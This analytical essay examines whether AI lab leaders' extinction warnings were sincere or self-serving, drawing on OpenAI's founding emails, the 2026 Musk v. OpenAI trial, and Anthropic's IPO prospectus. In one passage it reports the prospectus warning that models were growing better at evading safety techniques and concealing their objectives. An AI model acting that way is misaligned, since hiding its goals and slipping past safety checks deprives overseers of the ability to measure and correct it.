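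Altman had a respectable reason for waiting, since he suspected that more people would support the letter once the lab existed. A request for rules is also more credible from someone who would have to obey them. Still, he was willing to delay a call for action on what he considered a threat to everyone's survival to suit the launch of his organisation, and to present the call as a new idea. This supports the charge about timing, though it doesn't show that he disbelieved the warning.

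It is unclear what happened to the letter. Musk's lawyers say it came out on 28 October 2015 with more than 11,000 signatures, including Hawking's, but they have probably confused it with the Future of Life Institute's open letter on research priorities. Musk had privately given a second reason for regulation. When Hassabis heard rumours of the letter that April and wrote to him, Musk replied that good regulation might "accelerate AI in the long term", because without it a disaster could lead to a ban on research. He may have chosen an argument that the head of an AI lab would accept.

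### How the founders worded the launch

By November the founders were writing for a wider audience. On the 20th Altman proposed a bylaw under which staff would need the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted to refer to it in employment contracts. Such a rule could restrict the lab and would impress few outsiders, so it suggests real concern, though the board would have consisted mainly of the founders themselves.

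Two days later Greg Brockman, former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, sent Musk a link to a draft announcement. He wrote that he did not want to soften the message and would be comfortable with a stronger one. He thought it was most important that the announcement appeal to researchers, or at least those they wanted to hire. Musk preferred to aim it more at the general public, since there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us". He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

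On 8 December Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent", and that he wasn't sure Brockman understood this. Musk and Altman exchanged versions of the opening paragraphs. The draft Brockman had linked to survives as YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, so we can compare it with what OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December.

| Version | What it contained about danger | What it offered recruits |
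|---|---|---|
| Draft, November | Problems "ranging from job displacement to existential risk" | A share in an achievement owned by the world |
| Musk's opening, 8 December | The power of digital intelligence should not be "overly concentrated" | Low pay, but the right goal and structure |
| Altman's opening, 8 December | AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few" | Low pay, but the right goal and structure |
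| Published post, 11 December | Human-level AI could do great damage to society "if built or used incorrectly" | Difficult work, but the right goal and structure |

The founders were consciously writing to win staff and public sympathy, and they dropped "existential risk" along the way. If they had thought that talk of extinction would attract researchers, they would have had good reason to keep it. They evidently preferred to offer a good cause and independence from shareholders. Many AI researchers still regarded the fear of superintelligence as eccentric, so mentioning it might have put off the people the founders wanted to hire.

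Critics can fairly reply that with Musk as co-chair, the founders did not need to spell the danger out. Future Timeline's (2015) report on the launch noted that many of those involved, Musk most of all, had spoken openly of existential risk. It also quoted OpenAI as wanting AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the copy now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". Later recruits did hear about danger in some detail. Brockman's *The OpenAI Mission*, a post inviting people to apply, mentioned AGI that pursues goals its operator specified badly, malicious people who take over a system, and an economy that grows out of control without improving anyone's life.

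The mission was worth money to OpenAI. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay. He reported that the staff were unworried, because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Brockman gave Musk the figures in February 2016. Founding staff had accepted $175,000 a year plus shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, and the lab raised their salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. John Schulman gave up little or nothing, because DeepMind had offered him only $250,000, which he hoped to bargain up to $300,000.

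These numbers support Hao's view that a moral purpose let OpenAI compete with richer companies. They are also evidence that some who joined believed in that purpose, since Zaremba gave up a lot of income for it. Neither point is much evidence about extinction in particular, because a researcher could have joined to keep AI out of Google's hands or to publish freely.

The founders more clearly used openness to recruit staff. On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email criticising OpenAI's promise to share its research on the grounds that sharing might make the world more dangerous. The compilation conceals the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies him as Hassabis. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, whom OpenAI had hired from Google, replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to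 building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

This is the closest the emails come to the private admission that critics hope to find, but it concerns openness. Sutskever argued for sharing less later because an unscrupulous person with enough hardware might use published methods to build an unsafe AI that improved itself very quickly. He was writing to colleagues who were already committed, so he had less reason to exaggerate than Altman had in May. The founders also did not hide the plan completely. In March, Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired* saying that giving away all research might not be the best approach in the longer term.

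### What Musk wanted

Musk probably wasn't using talk of extinction to make money from OpenAI, since he gave far more than he could have expected to earn from a non-profit. He says he contributed over $44 million between 2016 and 2020, while *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) puts the figure at $38 million. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, Musk asked Altman to state publicly that Musk had no financial interest in it.

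Musk's fear of AI was tied to his rivalry with Google. In the argument with Page, which Musk's lawyers place in 2013, he warned that machines might make our species "irrelevant or even extinct" and called himself "pro-human". Later that year he learned that Google meant to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy it themselves and spent an hour on the phone trying to talk Hassabis out of the sale. Musk told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. He then began holding dinners about AI safety and how to counter Google.

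Most of this comes from Musk's own complaint, and he had an interest in appearing far-sighted. But emails from 2016, before the lawsuit, show the same preoccupation. That February he told colleagues that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever disagreed, saying the field still lacked key ideas. A few days later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if a lab with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. He meant these remarks to hurry his colleagues along, but they are consistent with what he had said to Page, to the guests at Zuckerberg's dinner and in public.

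Musk's usual remedy was to take charge himself. In 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money for computing power. According to OpenAI, as reported by Euronews (2026), Musk wanted a majority of the shares, control of the board and the post of chief executive, and withheld promised funding during the negotiations. He also tried to have Tesla absorb OpenAI. He had never insisted on a pure charity, and in November 2015 he had told Altman that an ordinary corporation with a non-profit beside it would probably be better.

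On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. They told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become the dictator. He had said he did not want to control the final AGI, they wrote, but the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying with the non-profit.

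Musk's wish for control isn't strong evidence that his fear was insincere. Someone who believes that a machine could destroy humanity has good reason to want it in safe hands, and most people trust themselves. But the fear gave him a reason to seek control that he wanted anyway, so it's hard to say how much each motive contributed.

The email leaves Altman's motives less clear. Sutskever and Brockman praised his judgement but said they had not been able to fully trust it during the negotiation, because they did not understand what he was trying to achieve. His reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected with his "political goals". They had worked with him for nearly two years and had heard far more of his private opinions than any critic. If they could not tell what drove him, outsiders should be cautious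 about claiming to know, whether they think him sincere or not. In his recorded answer the next morning, Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, but within two years he was running a company with a for-profit arm.

Two of OpenAI's founders also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had therefore been ready to ignore the question of who would control AGI. They compared this with experts who dismiss AI safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. The passage is good evidence that money influenced the two founders. However, it led them to neglect the danger for a while, whereas the accusation is that it led them to exaggerate it.

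### The trial of 2026

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. He ran a competing lab, xAI, and sought up to $150 billion from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Only two of his many original claims remained, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He was no longer suing for fraud, so the jury did not have to decide whether Altman had faked his fear of AI in 2015.

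Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also tried to keep the danger out of the courtroom. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Musk nevertheless testified that he had long had "extreme concerns" and had wanted a counterweight to Google, which at the time had all the money, computers and talent. He said that his worries had crystallised at a meeting with Page in 2015, Fortune (2026) reported. They must have begun earlier, because he had been warning the public since August 2014. He may have been thinking of a later conversation, but the error shows that these recollections can be unreliable even under oath.

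Each side accused the other of wanting money and power. OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes" after a lost power struggle. Altman testified that Musk had tried to kill OpenAI, and that the other founders had felt no single person should control AGI. He described a "particularly hair-raising moment" in 2017, when they asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died (Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Musk Wanted Control of OpenAI* (2026)). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Altman's honesty. Asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times when he had not. Most people would have to give the same answer, so it doesn't help us judge the blog post.

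Some observers concluded from the evidence that the founders' ideals had been a pretence. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* quoted Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. He asked whether anybody really believed that love of humanity was driving any of this, and answered, "It's power." Aguirre campaigns for limits on the AI labs and has reason to distrust them, but his institute also warns of extinction, so he was not suggesting that the danger was invented.

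The jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they made no finding on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose or whether its founders had ever feared what they were building. Musk said he would appeal.

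## Who in the AI business gains from warning, and who from reassurance?

In 2015, OpenAI's founders wanted to announce $1 billion for a non-profit lab. In November 2026, Anthropic raised about 80 times as much in a single share sale, ten weeks after Coxon and Hubinger had warned that AI might kill everyone. Some critics saw the warnings as part of the pitch to investors. But many people who play down the danger also have money in AI, some of them a great deal.

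### From danger to profit

The sales-pitch argument is that an AI capable enough to kill everyone could also do most paid work, so the company that owns it should be worth a fortune. On this view, investors who hear the warning pay more for the company's shares, some of which belong to the people who gave the warning.

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that because AI is hugely expensive and its business model is still speculative, investors will get their money back only if people use AI in almost everything they do. People will do that only if they think the technology is astonishingly good, and a warning of extinction suggests that it is.

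Seymour, in Jacobin, explains why the warning might favour particular companies. In his account, a one in ten chance of extinction becomes a reason to keep building AI rather than to stop, because if conscientious people don't build it with suitable constraints, worse people will. Marx puts more weight on publicity, and sees the environmental damage the companies do as the greater threat.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that if AI is dangerous, its power is worth paying for. A virus that could kill everyone is powerful, but nobody would pay a trillion dollars for a laboratory that could not contain it. Coxon and Hubinger were warning that a company might lose control of the AI it had built, and the company could not then sell that AI. The pitch therefore works best on investors who half believe the warning, because they are impressed by AI's power but don't expect it to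 kill them. There may be many such investors. The analysts and investors whom Peck interviewed in September disagreed about whether talk of extinction helped a share sale, but none of them seemed to be planning for extinction.

A lab also has safer ways to advertise its power than warning of extinction. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. A company with figures like these hardly needs such warnings to show that its product works. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected that the head of the company currently in the lead should not decide how fast everyone develops AI.

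A further difficulty comes from Serazio's own study of more than 70 television commercials for AI, which found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. The commercials offer help with organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. In their paid advertising, then, AI companies sell convenience. Serazio also calls AI deeply unpopular, and frightening people seems a poor way to change that. The warnings might still attract investors while the commercials attract customers, but then the warnings do little for the mass adoption that he says the whole bet depends on.

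Seymour's version is more plausible because it explains why investors might choose a lab that seems careful. Amodei reasons similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He added that Anthropic had kept informing the public about the risks even when this brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. A cynical founder could make this argument as easily as a sincere one.

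### What Anthropic told its investors

A company selling shares to the public for the first time must publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks of investing in it. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading began the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders, who sold about 24 million of the shares, and the rest went to the company, before fees. The previous record was $75 billion, set by SpaceX in June.

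Employees had a direct interest in the share price. Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, reported that staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day. Anyone at Anthropic who spoke about extinction in September therefore had a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected what they said.

OpenAI is further from going public. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June, and in August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By then Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue, and OpenAI's losses were widening. If alarm dependably raised money, OpenAI would have needed it more than Anthropic did. Altman did publish a long post alongside the June filing, but its main theme was that AI should be widely distributed instead of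 belonging to a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). He had written much the same for OpenAI's launch in 2015.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also warned that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which might make their safety harder to measure. It added that a catastrophe could cause more damage than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. It is hard to see that last warning as advertising, since it gives investors a reason to pay less for the company's shares.

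The risk section took up about a third of Anthropic's IPO filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in it, compared with 15,600 in the equivalent section of Meta's, and called the warnings the wildest in the history of such filings. Most of the section covered ordinary matters such as competition, lawsuits and contracts for computing power.

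Investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out an important risk. Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Hubinger had just given his own estimate to a very large audience. Anthropic's lawyers could hardly have left the subject out of the prospectus after that, so the warning doesn't show whether the company was boasting or sincere.

The prominence Anthropic gave the warning is more informative. In September, The State of AI had argued that extinction was an easy subject for Anthropic, because it set the company apart from its rivals, and that a document signed by its officers and directors would be a harder test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played the danger down. He found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company was trying to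 sound as normal as it could. Mowshowitz writes a newsletter for people who take the danger very seriously, so almost any treatment might have seemed too short to him. But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly complained that the filing contained little about the risks to people other than investors.

If warnings of extinction were a sales pitch, a company should emphasize them most to people about to buy its shares. Anthropic seems to have emphasized them less to those people than to the general public. A critic could reply that investors had already heard the warnings in September and did not need them repeated, but it seems likelier that Anthropic and its lawyers saw the subject as a drawback. Business journalists had expected this reticence. The mock prospectus in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026)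 breaks off at the phrase "terminal value" because the company does not want anyone thinking about the word "terminal".

### Did the warnings raise the price?

Anthropic's valuation gives little support to the idea that public alarm raises the company's value. In September, when Coxon resigned, people were talking of a valuation of about $2 trillion. That figure fell to $1.5 trillion and then to about $1 trillion, before Anthropic settled on a range of $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion, according to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. The expected value fell by about half during the most intense weeks of public alarm. Slower growth and a weak stock market probably explain much of the fall, so it doesn't show that the warnings lowered the valuation, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that they raised it a lot.

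Anthropic's final IPO price was above the range. The shares closed their first day 17% higher still, at just over $97, although American share indexes were at a seven-month low (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company was then worth about $1.76 trillion. By 28 November its value had slipped back towards $1 trillion (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Its value changed this much in nine days without any comparable change in what the company says about extinction, so it must depend mainly on other things.

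The critics' best evidence came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security. The shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, a gain of some $70 billion for a company valued at around $1 trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reported that Amodei was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to work such as security and alignment.

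Investors may have reasoned, as Serazio suggests, that a model worth delaying must be very powerful. They may also have been relieved that the company was lowering the risk of an expensive accident. Rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Some buyers on the Monday may have been betting on the model's ability to find such weaknesses rather than responding to a warning.

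A single morning's trading isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. A proper test would compare each lab's share price just after many different warnings with the prices of similar companies on the same days, leaving out days with other news. For most of the period, this was impossible for the labs themselves because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies whose valuations changed only when they raised money.

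The rise also bears on whether the delay was a costly signal. A delay that makes the company $70 billion richer is not a sacrifice, but Amodei could not have been sure of that gain beforehand. Six days earlier, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) had warned investors that models held back for safety earn nothing, and that share prices across the industry were based on the expectation of releases on schedule. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might discount the stock because the company is legally required to consider humanity as well as its shareholders. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* said analysts might judge Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released something better.

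The delay is therefore some evidence of sincerity. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but it did. However, six weeks is a short time for a company that had just raised $81.3 billion, and a cynic might have thought the good publicity was worth the delay.

### Most technology heads play the danger down

If alarm made AI companies more valuable, we would expect the heads of the most valuable ones to spread it. Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, checked this at the end of 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. He found that Musk was the only current head of a giant technology company to have said explicitly that AI could cause extinction. Bill Gates had signed the May 2023 statement, but he had held no formal post at Microsoft since 2020.

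The others mostly dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing us all was "overhyped". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. When Tim Cook of Apple was asked about extinction on television that month, he called for regulation and did not answer the question. Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to a warning in April 2023, when he named the loss of human control over the technology as a possible downside.

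In his April 2024 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, promised that the benefits of AI would "astound us all" and did not mention extinction. If warnings of extinction are a sales pitch, investors are the people they are supposed to impress, yet Jassy evidently thought he could convey the technology's power to them without the danger.

Lovely's comparison is good evidence against the claim that the tech giants invented the fear of extinction, but it is weaker evidence about the labs. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft already had enormous profits and customers they might scare away. A young lab with large losses has to raise money on what its technology might become, and the more dramatic that prospect, the stronger the case for investing now. Talk of extinction could therefore help Anthropic and hurt Apple. However, Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and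 Google had invested in Anthropic. If fear had reliably raised the labs' value, these companies would have had reason to repeat the warnings, or at least to keep quiet, but some of their leaders contradicted them.

People who offered reassurance may not have been speaking candidly either. Lovely quotes Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which says Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 because he did not want lawmakers to think that the sudden push into AI by companies like Facebook might harm the world. This is Metz's account of his motive, not something Zuckerberg is known to have said. Still, the account concerns someone who wanted less alarm, and it links commercial interest to a public position on extinction more directly than most of what critics have found about people who gave warnings.

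### Altman and Amodei change their tone

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of extinction when their companies were small or did not yet exist, and both sounded more optimistic as the companies grew. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, later began warning again.

| Date | Who | What he said or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Both | Signed the one-sentence statement on extinction |
| November 2023 | Altman | Said he did not think we would all go extinct and that AI was "going to be great" |
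| September 2024 | Altman | Published "The Intelligence Age", which does not mention extinction |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Published "Machines of Loving Grace", 14,000 words on how good life with AI could be |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Published "The Adolescence of Technology", 20,000 words on its dangers |
| June 2026 | Altman | Wrote about spreading AI widely, as OpenAI filed to sell shares |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Argued that political institutions were too slow for AI |
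| September 2026 | Amodei | Asked the whole industry to slow down |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Delayed his next model, but rejected a general pause |

Critics can explain the optimism of 2023 and 2024 by saying that alarm was no longer needed. On this view, alarm had drawn attention and money to the labs while few people took AGI seriously, and once ChatGPT was released, it did that by itself. The opposite explanation is that alarm had become a liability. In Lovely's account, growing companies came under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, and the fear of regulation may have mattered most. Only the critics' explanation implies that the earlier warnings were useful to the people who gave them.

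Altman told people not to expect extinction, and Amodei wrote his hopeful essay partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". If alarm had merely stopped being useful, we would expect the founders just to stop raising it. People usually try to correct a reputation when it is hurting them. OpenAI's founders had also dropped "existential risk" from their announcement in 2015, when they still needed to win everyone over. The record, especially Altman's, looks more like playing down an inconvenient belief than giving up a successful form of advertising.

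The two men may also have become less afraid, perhaps because chatbots mostly followed instructions. Lovely thinks it would be a mistake to conclude from this that anyone could control a superintelligence. Or their tone may have changed while their beliefs stayed the same. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can honestly say that it probably won't happen, and can write an essay about the other 90%.

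None of this explains why Amodei returned to the dangers in January 2026, when Anthropic was far bigger than in 2024. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called the new essay a warning about imminent risks but found its remedies more worth reading. Quartz also read it as a positioning statement, from a lab head who called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". If Amodei was preparing investors for a share sale, he started early, about five months before the company filed. In June, the month of the filing, he compared politicians in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, Tolkien's tree-like creature who takes a whole day to say hello. He was writing about the slowness of government, which would not obviously help to sell shares.

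Amodei's September essay fits the critics' timeline better, because it came about two months before the sale. His stated reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. But he also published it the weekend after Coxon resigned, when one of his own senior researchers had just publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone. A chief executive has to respond to events like these, so he may have been defending the company as much as promoting it.

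Anthropic already had the money from its share sale when Amodei announced the delay. This counts in his favour, but not decisively, because the banks handling the sale could still buy up to 147 million more shares, worth about $12 billion at the offer price. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI was like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the risk depended on the choices of the people who build it. This is reasonable, but it is also the best possible case for a careful builder. In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes that passage, along with his promise that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His warnings have grown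 stronger, but he has never concluded from them that Anthropic should close.

### What the sceptics own

Amodei is a billionaire because of the AI boom, and so is Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. They disagree about whether AI could kill everyone, so profiting from the boom cannot by itself explain what either of them says.

Huang told *The New Yorker* in November 2023 that he had never worried about AI. He said it was only processing data and was no different from a microwave oven. He owned between 3% and 4% of Nvidia, a stake worth more than $100 billion when the company reached $3.4 trillion a year later. Nvidia sells chips to almost every lab, so it profits whichever lab wins. If fear of extinction sold AI, Huang would have had as much reason as anyone to spread it. But he also had an obvious reason not to, since limiting the supply of chips would be the surest way to slow AI down.

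Venture capital firms are in a similar position. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and many smaller AI companies, wrote in June 2023 that the fear of AI had turned into a cult. A firm like his makes money when the companies it backs grow quickly and sell at a high price, so rules that slow them down reduce its profits. But his firm also owns part of the labs whose leaders give the warnings. If those warnings attracted investors, as the sales-pitch argument claims, he would have been damaging his own investment by dismissing them.

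LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist while telling the public that the labs exaggerated the danger to win favourable rules. Meta gave its models away and stood to lose from restrictions on open-source AI. He left at the end of 2025 and started a company to build a different kind of AI. He still had an interest in the debate, because investors in the new company have to believe that the systems other labs are building will fall short. LeCun had been sceptical since at least the 2014 dinner, long before Meta had open models to protect, though he was already working for Zuckerberg.

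Ng made his comparison with overpopulation on Mars in 2015, when he worked for Baidu. Three years later he started AI Fund, which creates and invests in AI companies. The fund can't have caused his opinion, but Baidu was also investing heavily in AI, so he has had a conflict of interest throughout the debate. The same is true of Goertzel, who attacked the "Scary Idea" in 2010 while working on OpenCog. He later founded SingularityNET, an AGI project that raised money by selling its own cryptocurrency.

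Thiel, the most colourful of these critics, said in lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025 that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. He worries that such a person would win power by talking constantly of catastrophe and offering safety from it. He is attacking the motives of people who give warnings, in religious language, and he can do so without denying that AI is dangerous. He also co-founded Palantir, which sells AI software to governments and companies, and has invested in AI since he backed DeepMind. But he already wanted faster technological progress when he funded Yudkowsky's institute 20 years before the lectures, so his more recent investments can at most have strengthened that view.

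The table sets out what the main groups might gain in either direction.

| Group | Possible gain from warnings | Possible gain from reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff of AI labs | Attention, recruits and a reason to fund a careful lab | Calmer customers and fewer delays |
| Large technology companies | Rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow | Public acceptance of products already on sale |
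| Chip makers | Government spending on a race for AI | No limits on what they may sell |
| Venture investors | Higher prices for labs they already own part of | Freedom for start-ups to grow and sell quickly |
| Safety organisations | Donations, and work testing AI models | Very little |
| Writers and academics | Readers who are frightened | Readers who are tired of being frightened |

Only the safety organisations clearly gain from warning, and the sums involved are small compared with the others'. Some of their members now oppose the labs. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies, so he benefits if people take the danger seriously, but he was plainly not trying to help Anthropic sell shares.

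Lab founders, chip makers and big investors have the largest stakes in AI, and they could profit from either warnings or reassurance. So the fact that someone has billions of dollars in AI isn't enough alone to predict whether that person will warn or reassure.

### Books, audiences and reputations

Most people who argue publicly about extinction own no part of an AI lab, and their rewards are much smaller. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo published an essay by Soares, who thinks the threat is real, and another by Marx, who is sceptical. Readers had to subscribe to see both in full. Soares had a book to promote and Marx hosts a podcast critical of the technology industry, so the exchange probably benefited both writers and Zeteo.

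The sums are tiny compared with a founder's shares, but they may matter more to the person who receives them, since a successful book can support a writer for years. A book about the end of the world is easier to sell than one about a modest risk, and an article dismissing such warnings as a marketing trick is easier to sell than one about mixed motives. Serazio, Seymour and Marx, or their editors, all chose headlines describing the warnings as a pitch or a way to make money.

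Reputation may be the strongest of these smaller interests, because it makes people reluctant to change their minds. Bezos has spoken about extinction only occasionally, so he could admit he was wrong without much embarrassment. Yudkowsky and LeCun have each defended one side of the question for more than a decade, and either would have to disown much of what he is known for if he admitted the same.

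## Were the warnings a bid for favourable regulation or political advantage?

A company can benefit from a warning that doesn't impress investors if the warning leads to rules that burden its competitors more than itself. Since 2023, engineers, venture capitalists and Republican politicians have accused the AI labs of seeking this kind of regulatory capture. Critics on the left mostly accuse the labs of the opposite, using the warnings to keep regulation away.

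### How a rule can protect the companies it restrains

A licensing law can help large companies by driving out smaller competitors. Suppose every developer of large AI models needs a licence, and the tests, audits and lawyers cost $50 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of it on the licence, while a start-up that has raised $40 million has to give up. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* made this argument in November 2023, pointing out that big companies already have compliance departments. Andreessen had put it more strongly on a podcast that July, saying that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" and that anyone in the business would need "fleets of lawyers" (Fortune, 2023).

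Open-source developers would also find it much harder than closed labs to comply with a recall rule. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI, told the Senate in May 2023 that an agency should have authority to recall products. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off if it proves dangerous, but a developer who has let the public download a model cannot get the copies back.

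Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, gave the best-known explanation of how regulation that favours an industry gains support. After joining a government council in 1976, Yandle, an economist, found that many regulators already understood economics, and that people in the affected industries sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He concluded that companies often want protection from competition and new technology, and that a carefully written regulation can provide it while the public sees only a good cause. His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold illegal alcohol when the bars were shut. The Cato Institute's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Recent Experience* describes a later version of the theory, in which a regulation needs both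 kinds of supporter to emerge and endure.

Bootleggers are an imperfect comparison for AI labs, because a bootlegger ignores the law while a licensed lab would have to obey it. Yandle's example of London's weavers is closer. They obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to have the dimensions they already used. A lab would gain in the same way from a law that required what it was already doing.

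In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) applied the model to AI that June. His Baptists were the people who believed in the danger, of whom he wrote, "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI suppliers and shut out start-ups and open source. He thought the bootleggers usually won, and gave the American banking reform of 2010 as an example, because the banks it was supposed to restrain grew much larger afterwards.

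This argument explains how companies might use a sincere warning, so it is compatible with a wholly honest AI safety movement. But Andreessen then blurred his distinction by arguing that anyone who received a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" was probably a bootlegger too. By that standard, nobody could work full-time on a danger and be sincere about it. One of his examples linked to a report from Stanford. The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of the essay, objected that the report's researchers already worked at Stanford and had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

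Andreessen was also trying to influence policy. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reported his explanation that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. His firm, a16z, later cited the same model as a reason for building its own political programme, which it said would stand up for start-ups. Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) finds the pattern everywhere in government, including in deregulation. The model also applies to Andreessen's own side, because freedom for small inventors is a moral cause and his firm owns shares in companies that would profit from it. He conceded that exposing people's motives was not enough and that readers should judge the arguments on their merits.

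### Ng's accusation and its successors

In 2015 Ng had called the fear of AI premature. In October 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported his view that the idea of extinction and the idea of burdensome licences had together produced a "massively, colossally dumb" policy. He said he favoured "thoughtful regulation". In his newsletter, which VentureBeat quoted, he wrote that his greatest fear for AI was that lobbyists would use overhyped risks to obtain stifling rules.

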